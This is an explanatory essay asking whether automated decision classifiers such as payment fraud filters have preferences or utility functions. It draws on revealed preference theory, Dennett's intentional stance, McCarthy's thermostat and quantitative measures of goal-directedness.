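# Do automated decision classifiers have preferences or utility functions?

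## Acceptance rules, preferences and utility functions

A decision classifier is a computer program that assigns each case it receives one of a small set of decisions. Spam filters do this with email, lenders' software with loan applications, and payment companies' software with card payments. Because these programs behave regularly, people often describe them as if they made choices, saying that a spam filter would rather let some junk through than lose a real message, or that a bank's software prefers borrowers with steady incomes. Economists and philosophers use such terms more strictly. For them, a preference is a ranking of options, and a utility function assigns numbers to the options to express that ranking. Whether the stricter terms apply to a classifier, or only to the people who build and run it, depends partly on how the program works and partly on what a preference is.

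### From features to a decision

An online shop might use a filter to screen card payments for fraud. The filter uses features of each payment, such as the amount, the age of the customer's account, and whether the card's country matches the delivery address, to compute a score that estimates the probability of fraud. It accepts the payment if the score is below a threshold of 0.2 and declines it otherwise.

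The computation can be simple. The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* describes a standard spam filter, the naive Bayes classifier, whose decision amounts to a sum of weights, one for each feature of the message. The same arithmetic works for payments. Suppose, with invented figures, that one payment in a hundred is fraudulent (the base rate), so the odds of fraud start at 1 to 99. An unfamiliar device is five times as common among fraudulent payments as among good ones, so it multiplies the odds by 5. A mismatch of countries multiplies them by 6. With only one of these features, the probability of fraud is 0.05 or 0.06, and the filter accepts the payment. With both, the odds rise to 30 to 99, a probability of 0.23, and the filter declines it. The weights come from taking logarithms, which turns the multiplications into additions.

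Commercial filters are larger but have the same structure. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, the model in Radar, the payment company's fraud product, uses hundreds of features of each payment to produce a score from 0 to 99, and by default Radar blocks payments that score 75 or above. The model's weights come from past data. According to Stripe's *Fraud scores explained*, the system compares each signal with patterns learned from earlier legitimate and fraudulent payments, and clear warning signs count for more than minor irregularities.

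A classifier's score is a prediction, and the threshold determines how to act on it. scikit-learn's *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, part of the manual for a widely used machine-learning library, separates these two problems, which are like estimating the chance of rain and deciding whether to take an umbrella. The library's default threshold is 0.5, which the manual describes as a poor choice for most uses. Doctors who screen for tumours will want to flag patients at a much lower probability, because a missed cancer does far more harm than another test. In the manual's insurance example, the threshold that maximizes the company's own measure of utility is about 0.02.

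Any threshold trades one kind of error against another. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a page from a machine learning course, sets out the four possible outcomes for a spam filter. The payment filter can likewise decline a fraud, decline a good payment, accept a fraud or accept a good payment. Raising its threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 makes it accept some good payments it would have declined, but also some frauds. A shop would choose 0.2 if an accepted fraud cost it four times as much as a lost good sale.

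The acceptance rule maps each payment to "accept" or "decline", and it contains less information than the program that implements it. If a programmer squared every score and moved the threshold from 0.2 to 0.04, the filter would still make the same decisions. Someone who sees only the decisions therefore cannot recover the scores or the threshold. A frozen rule is an acceptance rule that no longer changes after deployment.

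### Preferences and utility functions

A preference is always a comparison between options. Border (2012), in *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice*, points out that "I prefer to ride my motorcycle" raises the question of what the speaker prefers it to. Formal theory therefore starts with a relation between two options, "at least as good as", and usually requires it to be complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other. Transitivity means that if Cardiff is at least as good as Bangkok, and Bangkok is at least as good as Amsterdam, then Cardiff is at least as good as Amsterdam.

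The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses the example of a traveller who is comparing three cities as holiday destinations and likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least. An ordinal utility function assigns each city a number, with higher numbers for better cities. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the preference relation is complete and transitive. The numbers represent only the order of the options. Hicks and Allen pointed out in 1934 that one may number successive positions 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, and that one could not tell the two series apart from anyone's behaviour.

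This freedom makes averages of ordinal numbers meaningless. Suppose one coin toss yields an option numbered 2 or 4, and another yields an option numbered 0 or 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first toss looks better. But changing the top option's number from 5 to 10 keeps the four options in the same order and raises the second average to 5, which makes the second toss look better.

Evaluating risks requires a cardinal utility function, which ranks the options and also measures how far apart they are. In the standard method, an experimenter offers the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjusts the chances until the traveller is indifferent. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on the utility scale. Its utility is 0.75 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and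 Cardiff at 1, or 4 if Amsterdam is set at 1 and Cardiff at 5. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, but the traveller's attitude to the lottery determines the rest.

The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its prizes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that if a person's preferences over lotteries are complete and transitive and meet some further conditions, they rank lotteries as though by expected utility. This version fits the payment filter most naturally, because accepting a payment is a lottery whose possible outcomes are a good sale and a fraud, and the score gives the probability.

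None of this requires anyone to calculate. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, concede that people rarely maximise anything consciously, but defend the model because people often behave as if they did. Such as-if descriptions are common outside economics. Samuelson (1970), in his Nobel lecture, gave the example of a falling apple. Its motion can be described as constant acceleration towards the earth, or as the path that minimises a certain integral, computed from the apple's speed and position between release and observation. Both descriptions are correct, and the second treats the apple as a minimiser without implying that it has an aim. Samuelson argued that a maximum principle can be the more concise description in both economics and physics.

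### Menus and revealed preference

When we infer preferences from behaviour, it matters what else the chooser could have done. Economists call the set of available options a menu, and they describe a chooser by a choice function, which gives what the chooser picks from each menu. According to the theory of revealed preference, picking one option when another was available shows a preference for the first. For example, Da Silva and Bonini (2026) write in *Revealed Preference and Order Representation* that a consumer who buys one bundle of goods when they could also afford another reveals a preference for the bundle bought. Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preferences this way, so that economics could do without mental states altogether. Most economists did not follow him that far, but they kept the method of inference (*Preferences*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006).

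They also kept his consistency condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference. For a chooser who picks one option at a time, it requires that if x is chosen when y is available, y is never chosen from a menu that contains x. A traveller who picks Cardiff from all three cities but Bangkok from just Bangkok and Cardiff breaks the axiom. No utility function over the three cities can rationalise both choices, that is, make each chosen city the unique maximum on its menu.

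The weak axiom is demanding when the menus vary. With three options there are 24 possible choice functions, since the chooser has three possible picks from the full menu and two from each of the three pairs. Osborne and Rubinstein note that only six of them are rationalisable, one for each strict ranking of the options. The axiom is much less demanding when there are few menus. Someone who picks Amsterdam over Bangkok, Bangkok over Cardiff and Cardiff over Amsterdam has made cyclic choices, but they satisfy the axiom if those pairs are the only menus, because no two menus share the same two options. Border gives the general result that when the menus include every pair and every triple, a chooser who always picks something satisfies the axiom exactly when some complete and transitive ranking fits the choices.

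The preferences an observer infers also depend on how the observer describes the options. Osborne and Rubinstein retell a story about a diner in an unfamiliar city who chooses salmon over steak, learns that the kitchen also has snails and frog's legs, which he detests, and switches to steak. If the options are described only as dishes, he breaks the axiom. But he inferred from the snails that the kitchen was good, and if "steak from a good kitchen" and "steak from a doubtful kitchen" count as different options, a single ranking fits all his choices. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, imagine an employer who receives two candidates' files in a pile and picks candidate A. An observer infers a preference for A, but the employer always takes the top file, regardless of its contents.

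The payment filter raises both difficulties. For each payment, it has two options, to accept or decline that payment. It never chooses among three options or between two payments. If it accepts a payment scored 0.05 and declines another scored 0.35, it has not picked one over the other, and it would have accepted both if both had scored low. The claim that the filter prefers low-risk payments to high-risk ones therefore goes beyond what the log of decisions contains. And if the options are simply "accept" and "decline", the filter seems to reverse itself many times an hour. Including the payment's features in the description of each option removes the reversals, but descriptions that detailed allow an observer to rationalise any rule.

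### Whose preferences?

Even with the options settled, three things might have the preferences, and "the filter prefers low-risk payments" means something different for each.

When applied to the frozen rule, the sentence means that the rule accepts payments that score below 0.2. "Risk" here means estimated risk, so a fraudulent payment that scores 0.05 counts as low-risk. The rule treats a payment that scores 0.01 the same as one that scores 0.19, although the sentence suggests that it ranks payments by risk. An observer can check the claim using only the program or a long enough log.

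The rule and the people who maintain it form a larger system. The shop's staff watch fraud losses and complaints from honest customers, and they move the threshold in response. Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* describes three settings for merchants, which favour protection, revenue or a balance of the two, and an estimate of a change's effect based on the last four months of payments. Applied to this system, the sentence describes what the business is trying to achieve, and it is probably wrong if taken literally. A merchant wants sales without losses and tolerates some risk to make those sales. Suppose the customer's bank takes over liability for fraud on certain payments, as typically happens when the bank has authenticated the customer through the 3D Secure scheme. The staff then have a reason to accept such payments at a score of 0.4, but the frozen rule keeps declining them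 until somebody edits it.

It can be hard to tell whether the rule or the staff changed a threshold. Stripe also sells a control that blocks more payments during a fraud attack on a merchant and returns to the usual threshold afterwards. If no engineer changes this control, it is still a frozen rule, with the recent level of fraud as one more input. A log that covered only weeks without an attack would show a fixed threshold.

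The training process is the procedure that set the filter's weights in the first place. It takes past payments whose outcome is known and adjusts the weights to reduce a loss function, a formula that scores the errors. A common choice charges the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. A fraud that the model scored at 0.9 then costs 0.11, and a fraud that it scored at 0.1 costs 2.30. A good payment scored at 0.9 costs the same 2.30. Nothing here favours low-risk payments, and the number 0.2 appears nowhere, because the threshold comes in at a later stage, which scikit-learn advises engineers to carry out on separate data. If the training process prefers anything, it prefers some settings of the weights to others, according to how well they predict. (Engineers can write unequal costs into the loss function as well, and then part of the merchant's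 interest does enter the training.)

Training needs can also affect the decisions. Stripe alters the reported score for a small subset of payments to measure how well its models perform and to collect data for future models. An observer who treated every entry in the log as evidence of the merchant's risk preferences could misread those cases.

### Four positions and three tests

Writers who disagree about whether a classifier has preferences mostly disagree about what a preference is and where to look for it. Behaviourists, as Dietrich and List (2016) define them in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, treat preferences as only redescriptions of behaviour. On this view, a rule that makes consistent choices has preferences. Others, including philosophers who adopt the intentional stance (predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires), count a utility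 function as real when it explains or predicts behaviour better than a simpler description would. Mentalists hold that preferences are inner states that help cause choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some mentalists group machines with plants and institutions as things that lack such states. A fourth position attributes the preferences to the people who chose the data, the loss function and the threshold, and regards the classifier as their instrument.

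Three tests bear on the dispute. The first is whether a single utility function fits all the recorded decisions (consistency of choice). The second is whether the decision rule would change if its decisions had different effects, for instance if accepted frauds stopped costing the shop money (counterfactual adaptation). The third is whether a utility function inferred in one environment still predicts the decisions in another, such as a new country with different customers and a different base rate of fraud (stability).

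## The view that consistent choice is enough

For a behaviourist, a utility function is a summary of choices, so anything that chooses consistently has one, whether it is a person, a firm or a payment filter. This view depends on the modern meaning of utility, a word economists once used for a quantity of pleasure. In the modern theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, preference is the basic concept and the utility function is derived from it. If preferences are in turn only patterns of choice, an observer can derive a chooser's utility function from its choices alone, without knowing how it works inside.

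### From Samuelson to Afriat

The idea began as an attempt to get rid of utility. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, traces it to the belief, common among economists in the 1930s, that utility could not be measured. Samuelson concluded that a science built on utility had shaky foundations, and in 1938 he tried to derive the accepted laws of consumer demand from conditions on observable choices alone.

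Samuelson's weak axiom yielded most of utility theory's implications for demand. It implies, for example, that if the price of coffee rises and a shopper receives just enough extra money to afford the old basket, the shopper will not buy more coffee than before. But utility theory also implies that, with similar compensation, a small rise in the price of tea affects purchases of coffee exactly as much as a small rise in the price of coffee affects purchases of tea. The weak axiom does not guarantee this symmetry, which Samuelson at first thought unimportant. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker filled the gap with a stronger axiom, which forbids cycles of any length as well as direct reversals. This axiom gives the exact conditions under which a utility function exists, although the programme was meant to eliminate utility.

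Houthakker's result assumes that we know what the shopper would buy at every price and income, but real records are finite. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases. Suppose apples and loaves both cost £1 in week one, and a shopper spends £10 on six apples and four loaves. In week two apples cost £2 and loaves £1, and the shopper spends £10 on two apples and six loaves. The second basket would have cost only £8 in week one, so the shopper could have bought it then but chose the first basket instead. The first basket would have cost £16 in week two, which the shopper could not afford. The purchases are consistent, and they reveal a preference for the first basket.

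To state the theorem, write xₜ for the basket bought at time t, pₜ for the prices at that time, and pₜ·x for what any basket x would have cost at those prices. A utility function fits the whole list exactly when we can find a number Uₜ and a positive number λₜ for each purchase such that, for every pair of purchases s and t,

Uₛ ≤ Uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ)

Here Uₜ is the utility of the basket bought at t, and λₜ is roughly what one more pound was worth to the shopper at the time. If basket s would have cost less than the basket actually bought, the bracket is negative and s must have the lower utility. If s would have cost more, it may be better, but only by the extra cost multiplied by λₜ. (The theorem excludes functions that give every basket the same utility, since these would fit any purchases whatever.)

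With both λs set to 1, the two weeks give U₂ ≤ U₁ − 2 and U₁ ≤ U₂ + 6, which U₁ = 3 and U₂ = 0 satisfy. If the prices in week two were instead 50p for an apple and £1.50 for a loaf, the second basket would still cost £10, but the first would have cost £9, so each basket would have been affordable when the shopper bought the other. The inequalities would then require each basket to have a lower utility than the other, so no values could satisfy them. In general, a solution exists exactly when the purchases contain no cycle of this kind, a condition now called the generalised axiom of revealed preference. A computer can check this quickly even for long lists of purchases.

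Afriat's method also assigns a utility to baskets that the shopper never bought. The new basket replaces xₛ on the right-hand side of the inequality for each recorded purchase, and the smallest result is its utility. A basket of four apples and five loaves scores 2 by the week-one formula and 3 by the week-two formula, so its utility is 2, which is between the utilities of the two baskets the shopper bought.

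The procedure doesn't refer to a mind, so it works the same way whether the purchases came from a household or from a program that restocks a warehouse. But the utility function it yields is not unique. In the example, any U₁ from 2 to 6 would have worked. The constructed function also always has diminishing returns, so no finite list of purchases of this kind could show that a shopper's tastes lack them.

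The payment filter has no prices or budget, so Afriat's theorem does not apply to it directly, and a consistency test can find few contradictions in a log of single accept-or-decline decisions. The principle carried over from this history to the filter is that a record of choices is all the evidence needed to attribute a utility function.

### Mindless economics

An economist can use these techniques without taking any view on what preferences are. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) take a stronger position in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, which Dietrich and List reject and divide into three claims. The first is that only what people choose should count as evidence for or against an economic theory. The second is that a theory means no more than what it implies about choices, so two theories that imply the same choices are equivalent. The third is that a theory should represent choices, ideally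 as the maximisation of some objective function.

Gul and Pesendorfer were writing about economics, but their claims could also apply to a filter. An observer would identify its preferences from its decisions and could ignore its code. Squaring every score and moving the threshold to match would not change those decisions, so the filter would still be the same chooser. And if some function takes its highest value at the filter's decision in every case, then on this view the filter maximises that function in the only sense that matters.

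This view is more modest than it sounds because, as Beck points out, its behaviourism covers only the technical use of "preference" in economics. An economist who holds it can still say that she prefers red wine to white and mean to report a state of mind. In the technical sense, saying that a filter has preferences means that its decisions form a certain kind of pattern, which could be true of something with no mental life.

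### Modelling a network "as if"

Economists have already applied the method to machine learning. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025), in *Modeling Machine Learning*, study a neural network that reads chest X-rays. They ask why anyone would model such a system with economic theory when its inner workings can be inspected. They accept that inspection is better for some algorithms. For example, we can describe the simplex method, a standard procedure for finding the best solution to a problem with linear constraints, "as is". Modern networks are too complex for this. Engineers may understand each component, but nobody can analyse the whole mathematically, and custom additions make this even harder for commercial systems.

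Caplin and colleagues treat the network as economists treat a person or a factory. They write down a simple model of an agent that learns and then chooses as well as it can, work out what pattern of behaviour the model implies, and check whether the network's predictions fit that pattern. If they do, the network behaves as if it were such an agent. To get comparable choices, they train the network repeatedly under different loss functions, much as an experimenter might vary the rewards offered to human subjects. What the network learns under one loss function shows what it could have learned under another. One of their tests resembles Samuelson's weak axiom, and another resembles the generalised axiom that goes back to Afriat.

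This doesn't prove that classifiers have preferences, for two reasons. First, Caplin and colleagues take the network's utility as known, because engineers chose the loss function, rather than inferring it from the network's behaviour. They infer a set of "pseudo-costs" of learning, which need not correspond to any real expense. Second, an as-if model is a tool, and someone can use it while believing that real preferences involve more than it describes. Only behaviourists make the further claim that preferences involve nothing more.

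The argument from complexity is also weaker for simpler systems. A spam filter that adds up a few dozen weights is closer to the simplex method than to a deep network. Anyone with the code can explain exactly why it made a decision, so treating it as an agent saves no work.

### Thoma's defence

There are reasons besides complexity to ignore a chooser's internal workings. Most philosophers who write on decision theory treat preferences as mental states, because they want the theory to explain choices by people's beliefs and desires. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that even they should adopt the economists' behavioural reading, on which preferring one outcome to another just means that one chooses it, or would choose it, when both are available.

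Her main example is her own breakfast. She drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, when she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. As with the diner who switched from salmon to steak, a single ranking fits her choices only if the options are described in more detail, such as tea on the day of a meeting, with enough left for her flatmate and no train to catch. But someone who makes coffee half asleep thinks only of coffee, and may never have formed an attitude to the detailed option. If preferences were mental states, decision theory would not apply to that person. On the behavioural reading it does apply, because the person's choices are consistent at that level of detail, whatever produced them.

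Much of this carries over to a machine. On Thoma's reading, the theory requires only that choosers respond consistently to what they "believe or register" about their options, and she notes that researchers have applied it fruitfully to rats and pigeons. A filter registers a payment's features in that it takes them as inputs. Like the sleepy coffee drinker, it has no attitudes toward detailed options. No part of the program stores a ranking that places accepting a £60 order from a week-old account with a matching address above declining it. If lacking such attitudes does not disqualify the coffee drinker, it is hard to see why it should disqualify the filter.

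The behavioural definition is in one way easier to apply to software than to people. It includes choices that the agent would make but never has, and we can only guess at these for a person. With a frozen rule, an engineer can enter a hypothetical payment and see how the classifier labels it.

Thoma's account of explanation applies less well to the filter. She does not think that a behavioural preference explains much on its own. It reveals patterns from which we can infer broader desires, such as the wish to stay calm before a meeting, and those desires explain the choice. For the filter, the same inference leads to a fact about its weights, for instance that a mismatch of countries multiplies the odds of fraud by six. This fact explains the decision completely without being a desire.

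A behaviourist can accept a more modest kind of explanation, in which we understand one choice by seeing how it fits with the others. Thoma quotes the economist Ian Little, who in 1949 compared a consumer's preferences to a map of England, which is drawn only from the terrain and yet explains it. *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* (Vredenburgh 2019) develops an answer of this type to the objection that a preference cannot explain choices if it merely redescribes them. Whether it is worth describing a filter's preferences depends on whether that description is simpler than the filter itself.

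### What the chooser believes

The best-known objection to the behavioural view concerns belief. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, argues that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference, and that its defenders mistook a reasonable worry about testing theories for a ban on mentioning subjective states. A choice reveals a preference only to someone who knows what the chooser believed. Beck illustrates this with a case of Thoma's, in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi paste, thinking that it is avocado. An observer who infers that Sam likes wasabi will make bad predictions about what Sam will eat. If Sam had known it was wasabi, Sam's choice would have changed but Sam's preferences would not, so choices and preferences cannot be identical.

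Hausman illustrates the difficulty mainly with game theory. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and game theorists assign each player a utility for each of the four possible outcomes. But a player chooses only an action, not one of the four outcomes, because the outcome also depends on what the other player does.

The payment filter is in the same position. It chooses between accepting and declining, and never between a good sale and a fraud. To get from its decisions to a utility for those outcomes, an observer needs to know how probable the filter "takes" fraud to be, and the obvious candidate for that belief is the score. Let p be the probability of fraud and c the number of times worse an accepted fraud is than a lost good sale. Accepting is the better choice when pc is less than 1 − p, so a threshold of t implies that

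c = (1 − t)/t

A threshold of 0.2 gives a cost ratio of 4. If we read the squared scores as beliefs instead, the matching threshold is 0.04 and the ratio is 24. Both readings produce the same decisions, so the log is equally consistent with a filter that treats borderline payments as fairly risky and fraud as fairly bad, and with one that treats borderline payments as fairly safe and fraud as terrible.

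One reply is to include the chooser's beliefs in the description of the options. Sam chose "what looks like avocado", and that choice reveals nothing about wasabi. In *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020), Thoma accepts this much reference to the mind, which she calls a limited mentalism, but holds that preference itself can still be a matter of choice. According to Beck, Thoma requires the description of an option to agree with what the agent believes about it and to include any perceived feature whose presence or absence would change the choice. Beck objects that such features make a difference only because the agent's preferences depend on them, so Thoma is using information about motives without calling it that.

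That rebuttal is weaker against a filter than against a person, because an engineer can use behaviour alone to find out which features matter, by changing them one at a time and rerunning the program. But once options are described by their features, the filter's "preferences" are only that it accepts some kinds of payments and declines others. This restates the acceptance rule and no longer includes the cost ratio.

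The other reply keeps the cost ratio by treating the score as the belief. Beck notes that nobody can work out beliefs from behaviour without already knowing the preferences, so a behaviourist has to identify one of the two with something other than behaviour. This is difficult for a person, but a filter's score is stored in memory. An observer who reads it there, however, gives up Gul and Pesendorfer's first claim, because the evidence is no longer limited to choices. Some scores are also unfit to serve as beliefs, since Caplin and colleagues warn that a network trained with very unequal penalties for its errors can produce scores that badly misstate the chance of disease.

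A behaviourist who doesn't want to look inside the program could use the actual fraud rate instead. If a fifth of the payments just under the threshold turn out to be fraudulent, the behaviourist would take 0.2 as the filter's belief and infer a cost ratio of 4. Models of consumer choice make a similar assumption when they suppose that shoppers are fully informed about what they buy. This method fails when the filter is wrong about its customers. If thieves learn to imitate good customers, the share of fraud among those borderline payments might rise to two fifths. The same calculation would then give a cost ratio of 1.5, implying a much weaker preference for avoiding fraud, even though nobody had changed the filter's code.

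## The view that a utility function must earn its place by predicting

Any system that follows a fixed rule, such as a payment filter, behaves consistently with some utility function. A stricter view also ignores a system's inner workings, as behaviourism does. On this view, an observer should attribute beliefs and a utility function to a system only if doing so predicts its behaviour better, or with less effort, than a mechanical description would. To decide whether the filter qualifies, an observer would compare the two descriptions, and some researchers have tried to quantify that comparison.

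### The intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical makeup and the laws of physics, as a cook does informally when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed. We can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at the outside, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs.

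The strategy works on people almost all the time, and Dennett extends it to clams, thermostats and chess computers. An opponent can predict, without seeing any code, that a chess program will not take a knight if it would later lose a rook by doing so. Dennett concludes that a system is a believer in the fullest sense if the strategy yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes an earlier, more guarded passage, in which he set aside whether such systems really have beliefs and required only that the strategy be the most efficient way to predict them.

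Efficiency matters because the intentional stance also works in cases where nobody needs it. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into a second-best path. The advice was sound, but physics explains the same facts without attributing desires to lightning. For the payment filter, the main alternative is the design stance. A merchant who knows the threshold and sees a score of 0.35 can predict, without considering the filter's desires, that it will decline the payment. A customer who sees neither might do better to reason that the shop's software is trying to catch thieves, and that a £900 order from a new account looks like theft. The most efficient description can therefore differ between observers, even though how well each description predicts is a matter of fact.

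### The thermostat

The computer scientist John McCarthy reached a similar position from building programs. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he argued that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine.

McCarthy's simplest case is a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature and off when it is a degree above. He ascribes three possible beliefs to it, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes no beliefs to it about the weather, or even about whether the heat is on. When several ascriptions account for the same behaviour, he prefers the one with the fewest beliefs, so he ascribes none to stones.

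He concedes that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat. They are useful because the same beliefs and goal describe all thermostats, even though thermostats measure temperature by various mechanisms. They can also help with repairs. When the upstairs of his house overheated, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat that the water was cold. Neither did, and the cause was a stuck valve.

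A utility function can offer the same generality for filters. Two shops might use models with different weights, one scoring payments from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 99, so their thresholds are not comparable. If both act as though an accepted fraud costs four times as much as a lost sale, their shared cost ratio of 4 describes what they have in common. If one shop then becomes stricter and declines every payment with at least a 5% chance of fraud, its ratio rises to 19. McCarthy gives a similar reason for ascribing beliefs to a program even when we have its complete code, because the difference between two programs may be easiest to express as a difference in what they believe.

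McCarthy did not expect such descriptions to hold in every situation. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), he argued that concepts like belief have meaning only within approximate theories, and that critics unjustifiably undermine them by demanding a test that would work in every possible state of the world. If the wires from a thermostat to the furnace were cut, he would still say that the thermostat knows the room is too cold, because saying so may help someone fix the fault.

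### The vending machine

Dennett's best-known machine, an American soft-drink machine, follows a fixed rule for accepting quarters and rejecting other objects. When it accepts a coin, its coin tester enters a state that we might describe as registering a genuine quarter. Occasionally it accepts a worthless metal slug or rejects a good quarter. We call these mistakes because we assume that the device detects quarters, rather than quarters and certain slugs, but nothing in its mechanism determines which description is right. Dennett says the intentions of its designers, owners and users determine this.

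Suppose somebody ships the machine to Panama. For some years American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters, and the machine cannot tell them apart, so it accepts both. In Panama, though, the balboa is the right coin, and a US quarter counts as a slug. According to Dennett, if the new owner chose the machine for its ability to detect balboas, the state it enters on accepting a coin is about balboas from the first coin onwards. If it arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, although people there might soon find a use for it.

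We can treat the payment filter's utility function in the same way. Suppose fraud researchers copy the program to collect suspicious payments for study, and keep whatever it declines. When the copy accepts a fraudulent payment, the researchers lose an example to study, and when it declines a good payment, they waste time examining it. The copy uses the same rule, but an observer who considered its purpose would no longer attribute to it a cost ratio based on lost money and lost sales.

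Many philosophers would agree with this about machines but insist that a person's thoughts have meaning independently of any interpreter. Dennett, however, thinks that the same practical rules of interpretation apply to human minds, and that there is no deeper fact beyond what those rules yield. On his view, a filter and a person differ greatly in how much the intentional stance helps us predict them.

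### Devices and agents

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this comparison into a calculation. They call a system a device when they describe it directly by how its outputs depend on its inputs, and an agent when they describe it by the function it optimises. An observer starts by treating the two as equally likely. The observer then predicts the system's behaviour as a device using a mixture, which is a weighted average of the predictions of many possible devices, and as an agent using a second mixture over agents with different goals. In the most general version, each extra bit of length halves a description's weight, so simpler descriptions count for more.

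After observing the system, the observer applies Bayes' rule, which with even starting odds gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the probability that the agent mixture gave to the observed behaviour, and M_d is the probability that the device mixture gave to it.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device responds only to its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. With four moves and six kinds of cell, there are 24 situations and about 10¹⁴ deterministic devices. In each situation, the device mixture starts by giving every move a probability of 1/4. If the triangle makes the same move each time, the mixture gives that move a probability of 2/5 on the second occasion and 1/2 on the third. An agent aims to reach one of the balloons and takes a best step towards it, except for some unknown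 share of errors.

The results are negative log likelihoods, a logarithmic penalty common in training, computed here from a mixture's predictions of the whole path. Lower numbers are better, and a mixture that scores 1 lower than another assigned the path about 2.7 times the probability.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
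| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Taking a roundabout route to a balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The agent mixture made the straight path over 900 times as probable as the device mixture did. The triangle still counted as an agent when it took a roundabout route of 66 steps instead of the 36 it needed, because the balloon was hard to reach. Neither description predicted the random path well.

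The wall-following triangle is the case most like the payment filter. An observer might say that the triangle wants to avoid walls, but Orseau and colleagues note that this seems less like agency once we can describe the triangle as turning right whenever a wall is in front of it. Their figures don't quite prove this, because the agent mixture contained only the four balloon goals. The test therefore shows only that the triangle was not heading for a balloon. If the mixture had included a goal of avoiding walls, the result might have been closer.

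A thermostat is a borderline case for a similar reason. "Start heating if the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple, so neither description has much advantage. A reactive system is not necessarily a device. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go. The network can play well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it is a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas the goal of winning at go is very simple to state.

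How we classify the payment filter depends on how much of it we try to describe. If we take the score as given, "accept below 0.2" and "maximise profit when a fraud costs as much as four lost sales" each contain one number, and we can calculate either number from the other. The filter is then a borderline case, close to the thermostat.

If we include the calculation of the score, the filter looks more like AlphaGo, because its weights also form a long list. But stating the filter's goal does not replace that list as it does for AlphaGo. The rules of go determine which positions win, so someone with the goal, the rules and enough computing time could work out good moves. No short set of rules determines which payments are fraudulent. To derive the filter's decisions from its goal, an observer would also need an estimate of the fraud risk for each kind of payment, which is the information the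 long list of weights contains.

The answer also depends on how the observer measures simplicity. If the measure ignores computing time, a device description can include a complete planning program, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of that program to the description. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising descriptions that take longer to run, which makes it harder to redescribe an agent as a device.

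### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaced the choice between two classes with a score for each proposed utility function. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better an observer predicts a system's behaviour by assuming that it is optimising that function than by guessing at random.

Real agents make mistakes, so the observer considers agents at every level of competence. For each level of expected utility that a decision rule could achieve, the model uses the most random rule that achieves it, and so assumes nothing further about the agent. When there is only one decision to make, these rules have the form

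P(d | s) ∝ exp(β · EU(d, s))

where s is the situation, d is the decision, and EU is the expected utility of making that decision in that situation. The number β measures rationality. At zero the choice is random, and as β grows the agent picks the best option more reliably. With a negative β, it favours the worse options. The observer chooses the β that best predicts the actual decisions, and MEG is the resulting gain over a random guess among n options:

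MEG = max over β of E[ln P(d | s)] − ln(1/n)

The main example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or its right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The utility function is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. The best-fitting model also moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, so the average log probability of its predictions is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. A random guess gives ln(1/2), or −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. If the mouse always went to the cheese, the model could predict every move and the score would be 0.69, the maximum for one decision between two options.

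The score measures evidence, so it is lower when success is easy. In an experiment on a grid with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues extended the goal from one square to four. The best policy's score fell from 37.8 to 18.9 because more policies would have done well at the easier task.

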